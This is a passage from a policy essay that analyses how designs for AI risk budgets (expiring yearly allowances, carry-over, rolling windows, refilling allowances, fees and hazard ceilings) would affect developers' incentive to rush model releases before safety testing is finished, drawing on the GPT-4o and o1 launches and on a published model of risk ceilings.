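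Outsiders also can't easily tell what a company would have done otherwise. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and was going to use its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Another thought an employee would probably expose such a public claim if it were false. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the earlier pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable slowdowns, not "ad hoc decisions".

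### Rivals, investors and quarterly results

All the haste described here happened without a risk budget. OpenAI set GPT-4o's launch date around Google's conference. Four months later, it launched o1 while trying to raise up to $7 billion from investors. Kahn and colleagues report that chief executive Sam Altman pushed for a quick release, largely to show those investors that OpenAI was still ahead. Many staff thought the model wasn't ready, and the team that refines models after training was still working on o1 weeks after the launch, though it normally finishes beforehand. Two members of OpenAI's board committee on safety responded that the company had tested o1 rigorously and released it safely.

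Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledge the competitive pressure. Amodei writes that competition driving a "race to the bottom" is "very real", though he believes companies can also push each other to be safer. OpenAI argues that the industry needs shared rules so that cautious developers don't fall behind. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) treats the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends as a sign of pressure from investors to keep releasing models.

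These pressures could hide the effect of a risk budget or make it look larger than it is. If three developers released models in the last week of December, they might have been using up an expiring allowance, or two of them might have been responding to the third. A regulator could distinguish these explanations by comparing developers within the same December, when all would face the same rivals but only some would have allowance left. The others could still release any finished models that assessors had already charged to the budget. If they didn't hurry to do so, but the developers with allowance left did hurry, the allowance would be the likely cause. With so few developers, it might take several years to see a pattern.

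Competition could also spread a rush that began with one developer's expiring allowance. OpenAI moved its launch to May 13 because of what Google planned for May 14. Similarly, if a developer released a model on December 28 to use up its allowance, a rival that had intended to test until February could respond by releasing its own within days. The rival would need its own allowance, but under a calendar-year budget it would have a full new one on January 1.

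For most of the year, however, a budget might reduce the kind of haste that affected GPT-4o. OpenAI faced no obvious penalty in May 2024 for finishing its tests late. If assessors had counted more risk against the budget for an untested model, launching the day before Google would have used allowance that OpenAI could have saved for o1 in September.

Quarterly reporting is a newer source of pressure for Anthropic, whose shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Oyer and Larkin found that manufacturers and software sellers move sales to suit the end of a financial period, but timing a model release this way is less useful. A software company can record a large sale on the last day of a quarter. An AI company earns much of its money from subscriptions and usage, which build up day by day, so a model launched on December 30 adds almost nothing to that quarter's revenue. Executives might still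 want a new model to present with the results, which would put the pressure a few weeks after the quarter ends.

Anthropic announced its delay in pretraining 11 days after the listing, so public shareholders did not prevent it from disclosing a slowdown. But this is a weak test of their influence, because starting a run in January instead of November would barely change either quarter's revenue. A better test would be whether Anthropic delayed a finished model that needed several more weeks of safety work when it was about to report disappointing results. Google and Meta have published quarterly results for many years, so a researcher could also check whether they release models closer to quarterly reporting dates than OpenAI does, or than Anthropic did before it was listed.

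## Budget rules that weaken the incentive to rush

A regulator can't stop rivals and investors from hurrying a developer, but it can avoid adding a deadline of its own. In mid-December, a developer might have 0.4 percent left of a 1 percent annual risk allowance. Releasing its new model now would use 0.3 percent, while releasing it after six more weeks of testing would use only 0.1 percent.

As before, suppose the delay costs $60 million in sales, and each 0.1 percent of allowance is normally worth $100 million in later releases. Assessors count the whole risk of a release against the allowance on the day of release. The table shows, for each rule, what the developer gains or loses by waiting, and the most risk it could create within a few days if it had saved as much allowance as the rule permits.

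| Rule | Effect of waiting on the developer | Most risk within a few days |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, unused allowance expires | Loses $160 million | 2% |
| Full carry-over | Gains $140 million | No fixed limit |
| Carry-over of up to 0.2% | Loses $60 million | 2.2% |
| Carry-over of up to 0.3% | Gains $40 million | 2.3% |
| Rolling 365-day window | Gains about $105 million | 1% |
| Steady refill, maximum balance of 0.5% | Gains about $125 million | 0.5% |
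| Fixed windows with a different end date for each developer | Loses $160 million if its own window is about to end | 2% |
| Fee of $100 million per 0.1%, with no budget | Gains $140 million | No limit |

Losing $60 million in sales is as bad for the developer as losing 0.06 percent of allowance. So under any of the budgets, the developer gains by waiting to test only if that leaves it with over 0.06 percent more allowance than releasing now would. With a fixed window, waiting leaves it with 0.1 percent less, because the release then counts against next year's budget.

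### How much carry-over is enough

Under full carry-over, releasing now would use allowance worth $300 million, so the developer would rather wait and lose $160 million. The drawback is that saved allowance accumulates, and a developer could use it all at once.

A limit on carry-over keeps the stock of unused allowance small, but if the limit is too low, the incentive to rush returns. Suppose the developer may carry over at most 0.2 percent. If it waits, it carries 0.2 percent into the new year, loses the other 0.2 percent and uses 0.1 percent on the release, which leaves 1.1 percent for the rest of the year. If it releases now, it has 0.1 percent left to carry over and also ends up with 1.1 percent. Waiting to test therefore saves no allowance and loses $60 million in sales. Waiting benefits the developer only if the limit is above 0.26 percent. Britain's most generous limit, which lets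 large capital programmes carry over 20 percent of their budget, would be too low.

A regulator could instead let developers carry over allowance only for a named model that is still under assessment. This developer would keep 0.3 percent, use 0.1 percent in late January and have 0.2 percent left for other releases, so it would gain $140 million by waiting. But other developers might submit half-finished models in December and exaggerate the models' risks to keep allowance that would otherwise lapse. A two-month grace period would help this developer less. It could use old allowance for the January release, but unless it had other releases ready, it would lose the rest and waiting would still cost it $60 million.

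### A window that moves every day

Under a rolling window, the total risk from the developer's releases over the past 365 days may not exceed 1 percent on any day. Suppose it used its 0.6 percent in three equal releases, on January 10, May 10 and September 10. If it releases nothing more, its room for new releases stays at 0.4 percent past December 31 and rises to 0.6 percent on January 10, when the first release drops out of the total.

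Allowance still expires under this rule, but gradually. A developer that always leaves 0.4 percent of its room empty uses 0.6 percent a year and never gets to use the rest, because empty room can't be saved for later. If 0.1 percent of room is worth $100 million a year, leaving 0.3 percent empty for six weeks costs about $35 million. The developer therefore gains less by waiting than it would under full carry-over. It still gains, because an early release would fill 0.3 percent of its room for a whole year, while a tested one would fill only 0.1 percent.

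Engineers use the same rules to limit how often someone can send requests to a server. *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems* (Guan, 2026) explains that a fixed window can let through double the limit when requests fall on both sides of a boundary. A rolling window prevents this, but the server has to record the time of every request. For a million users with a limit of 100 requests each, a rolling window needs 800 megabytes and a fixed window needs 16. A regulator with a dozen developers would have so few records that it could keep them in a spreadsheet.

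A rolling window also keeps the penalty for a mistake from shrinking as the year ends. If assessors raise their risk estimate in late December for a recent release, the extra risk counts against the developer's budget for most of the following year.

The new problem is that bursts of releases can repeat. A developer that uses its whole allowance on March 1 cannot release anything for a year, then gets it all back on one day. If the regulator gave every developer a full allowance on the day the scheme began, several might use most of it in the first week and get it back together a year later, which would give the industry a shared reset. To avoid this, the regulator could start with a small allowance and raise it over the first year.

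### An allowance that refills

A rule called the token bucket limits bursts more tightly. Each user has a bucket that fills with tokens at a steady rate, and each request removes one. Tokens that arrive when the bucket is full are lost. Guan cites Amazon and the payments company Stripe as users. Under a similar rule for risk, a developer might accrue an allowance of 1 percent a year, or about 0.0027 percent a day, up to a maximum balance of 0.5 percent.

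The rule guarantees that over any period of length T, a developer can use at most

rT + b,

where r is the refill rate and b is the maximum balance. Shenker, Partridge and Guerin (1997), in *Specification of Guaranteed Quality of Service*, an internet standard, apply this limit to data traffic. In the example, the limit is about 0.51 percent over three days, whatever the date. Over a year it is 1.5 percent, because a developer could start with a full balance. A regulator that wanted no more than 1 percent in any year would have to cut the refill to 0.5 percent a year, or apply a rolling limit as well.

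If the developer releases its model now, its balance falls to 0.1 percent and grows to about 0.215 percent by the end of January. If it waits, the balance reaches the maximum of 0.5 percent, then falls to 0.4 percent when it releases the tested model. Waiting therefore leaves it with 0.185 percentage points more allowance, worth $185 million, and costs it $60 million in lost sales.

Some pressure to rush remains once the balance is full, because the developer then loses each day's refill, worth about $2.7 million at these prices. If its balance had already been 0.5 percent in mid-December, it would have gained only $25 million by waiting, and it might have skipped a test that reduced the risk by less. A higher maximum would relieve this pressure but allow larger bursts. The rule becomes full carry-over with no maximum and a hazard ceiling with a maximum close to zero.

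### Different dates for different developers

The regulator could keep fixed windows but end one developer's in December, another's in April and a third's in August. A developer whose own window was about to end would have the same incentive to rush, but the assessors would have a steadier workload. Staggering would also lower the maximum risk the industry could create in a few days. If three developers share a reset date, each can use one full allowance just before it and another just after, for a combined risk of about 5.9 percent. With separate dates, only one developer at a time can use two allowances in this way, while the others can use at most one each, so the maximum combined risk falls to about 3.9 percent.

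Competition could undo some of this benefit. A developer that rushed out a model in April might provoke its rivals to release theirs, as Google's conference provoked OpenAI to release GPT-4o. The rivals would probably have allowance left because their windows were still open. Developers might also take advantage of one another's expiry dates. For example, two companies working on a model together could release it under whichever company's allowance was about to expire.

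### A fee for each unit of risk

A fee on risk would not create a year-end deadline. If developers paid $100 million for each 0.1 percent of risk, then in any week of the year, releasing now would cost this developer $300 million and waiting would cost it $160 million, including lost sales.

A fee alone doesn't limit total risk, however. At this price, a developer with a model worth $5 billion would gain by releasing it even if the release had a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Charging for the full expected harm instead would amount to a ban, because no company could pay it. Even if the regulator valued each life at only $1 million, a 0.1 percent chance of killing eight billion people would cost $8 trillion, 80,000 times the fee in the example.

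A fee could work better alongside a budget. If allowance expired on December 31 but developers also paid more than $80 million for each 0.1 percent they used, the developer in the example would do better to wait. Its allowance would soon be worthless, but releasing now would cost over $240 million in fees.

### A ceiling on the rate of risk

A hazard ceiling limits the rate of risk at every moment, so a developer cannot save up risk allowance to use before a deadline.

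Gan models a ceiling in an economy where developers divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. He separates two sources of danger. State hazard comes from running a model of a given capability, and it adds up for as long as the model is in use. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability rises, and going more slowly doesn't reduce it. The rate of risk is

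λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F)·Ḟ]·e^(−S),

where F is capability, Ḟ is the speed at which it rises, h(F) is the state hazard, k(F) is the step hazard per unit of capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. If the ceiling is c, the fastest a developer may advance is

Ḟ = [c·e^S − h(F)] / k(F).

The more a developer knows about safety, the faster it may develop new models. If the model it already runs exceeds the risk ceiling by itself, stopping development isn't enough, and the developer would have to restrict that model.

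Waiting helps only if developers learn something in the meantime. In one version of Gan's scenario, safety research achieves nothing and limits on computing power delay development by a year. The chance of catastrophe then rises by 5.4 percentage points, because developers run dangerous models for longer.

In the model, capability rises smoothly, so a developer can fit an advance under the ceiling by slowing down. Real launches are harder to fit. A ceiling of 1 percent a year allows about 0.0027 percent a day. If assessors count a release's whole risk on the launch day, the tested AI model in the December example would have more than 36 times the risk allowed by the daily ceiling, and the untested one about 110 times. The developer could not release either, however long it waited.

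A gradual launch might solve this. Suppose the developer adds users every day, each group of users brings an equal share of the risk, and the developer's other models use none of the ceiling. The untested model would take 110 days to reach everyone. Testing for six weeks and then launching over 37 days would take 79 days, so the developer would finish a month sooner.

But some risks can't be spread out over time. If a training run might produce a model that escapes its developer's control, the developer can't take a tenth of that risk each week. The regulator would have to forbid the run or average the rate over a longer period, and averaging would turn the ceiling on the rate back into a small budget.

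### How a deadline brings the pressure back

Governments may put a time limit on a slowdown because they fear a rival country will overtake them. Gan therefore adds a development deadline, under which no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. Development at full speed takes 18 months in his scenario, so developers have 30 months in all. He sets the ceiling at 4.92 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. He chose that figure to cause a delay of exactly 12 months if safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply.

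At full speed, the companies exceed the ceiling from month 13 onwards, and three-quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would create 57 times the permitted hazard, so researchers would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If developers put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole reduction 17.2 months, or longer if the research were less productive.

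| Productivity of safety research, compared with the assumed level | Can developers keep to both the ceiling and the deadline? |
|---|---|
| Below 57% | No, under any rule |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown |
| 69% or more | Yes, if they do a year of safety research first and then put all spare computing power into it |

The policy in the last row reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. The chance falls to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as assumed, though nobody knows how productive it is. But customers would get no AI services from these companies for the whole 30 months, and would lose 13 percent of the value of those services over five years. The results also assume that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard.

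If it turns out to be half as productive as assumed, keeping to the ceiling delays development by 25 months, more than twice the delay the deadline allows. A government that discovered this late in the period would have to raise the ceiling or miss the deadline, and developers would press it to raise the ceiling just as the models became most dangerous. Gan notes that the same calculation would apply to a budget for total risk. A rule without an expiry date can therefore still cause a rush if the government sets a deadline for finishing development.

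A limit on total risk would still be useful alongside a ceiling. If the three companies stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent, slightly higher than the 75 percent at full speed. The simulated risk is much lower because the companies spend most of the period well below the ceiling.

### Safeguards for any window

A minimum assessment period would protect testing time directly. If assessors must have a finished model for at least 45 days before its release, a developer that wants to launch by December 31 has to submit it by November 16. Developers might then rush to submit models in November, but assessors would still have 45 days, compared with the nine that OpenAI's safety teams had for GPT-4o.

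Developers might submit unfinished models to start the clock early, so any major change to a model would have to restart it. Safety fixes would have to be exempt, or developers would have a reason not to make them.

A regulator could also cap the risk of any single release. A cap of 0.2 percent would settle the December example under any of the rules, because the developer couldn't release the untested model at 0.3 percent but could release the tested one at 0.1 percent. Shenker and colleagues have an equivalent in their standard, which limits the size of a single packet of data (M) as well as the peak rate at which a user may send data (p). The full limit over a period of length T is

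M + min[pT, rT + b − M].

With a cap of 0.2 percent per release, a peak rate of 0.1 percent a week and the refilling allowance described above, a developer could use at most about 0.24 percent in three days, less than half of what it could use without these rules.

The cap would tempt developers to split one risky release into several small ones, so assessors would have to count related changes together. It would also do little about a December surge of small changes, such as relaxed safeguards on models already in use, though the peak rate would help with those.

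The regulator should also set next year's budget regardless of how much each developer used this year. Suppose it cut the next budget by whatever a developer had left over. In the December example, the developer would have 0.4 percent left if it waited and 0.1 percent if it didn't, so waiting would reduce its next budget by an extra $300 million. Under full carry-over, that would turn the $140 million gain from waiting into a $160 million loss, the same as if the unused allowance had expired.

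Even with a ban on such cuts, the regulator could lower the budget over time. It could announce in advance limits of 1 percent for the first year, 0.8 percent for the second and 0.6 percent for the third. It could base later limits on evidence from the whole industry, so that no developer's restraint would have much effect on its own limit. It would still have to resist pressure to tighten the schedule early after a quiet year.

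### Can assessors estimate the risk at all?

All the risk budgets here depend on numbers that assessors may be unable to produce. Westover (2026) argues in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that there is no mature science of AI risk assessment, and that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments while companies pressed them to let development continue. Companies would then probably carry on dangerously with official approval. The AI Futures Project published this argument on the same blog as its proposal for a monthly risk limit.

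The available estimates support the objection. Ziosi and colleagues point out that there is no relevant historical data on loss of control over AI, and that numerical scores can suggest false precision, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk or to allocate resources. A risk budget uses scores for both purposes.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgments of 272 experts, but warns that their probabilities may be less accurate than those of practised forecasters, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried about AI. Estimates of the overall danger range from 5–10 percent in surveys of AI researchers to 75 percent in the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety's estimate of a 25 percent chance of an AI takeover by 2100. These figures describe different events and periods,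 but if informed people disagree this much, it is hard to trust an assessor to tell 0.3 percent from 0.1 percent.

The incentive to test depends less on accurate risk estimates than the safety limit does. Suppose every estimate is a third of the true risk. The developer may then cause a real risk of 3 percent a year instead of 1 percent, which is a serious failure. But releasing the untested model still uses three times as much of the allowance as releasing the tested one, so the developer has the same reason to test. Assessors may also find it easier to judge whether six weeks of repairs made a model safer than to estimate how dangerous it is. The errors must be consistent, though. If assessors give lower estimates when they are in a hurry, the incentive fails too.

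The regulator could also count uncertainty against the risk budget. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice requires a safety margin to cover the limits of an assessment, although companies often leave it out. Suppose assessors deduct the top of their estimated range instead of the middle. In December they might put the untested model's risk at 0.1 to 0.9 percent, so a developer with 0.4 percent left in its budget couldn't release it. More testing might narrow the range to 0.05 to 0.2 percent, which would allow the release. Developers would then have a reason to test even when they expected the best estimate to stay the same. But the width of the range would still be a judgment, and companies would press assessors to narrow it.

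These replies support using risk estimates to reward testing, but not relying on them as the main protection against catastrophe. Westover agrees that risk assessment matters, but would start with rules that don't require a numerical estimate, such as a ban on using any model less than six months old for AI research. Lifland and colleagues also recommend starting with simpler rules and moving towards a risk limit later.

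Some of the simpler rules would also need careful timing. A yearly limit on computing power for AI research could cause a surge in December if companies saved part of their allowance and then rented extra machines to use it up. A daily limit would avoid this because companies couldn't save unused allowance for later.
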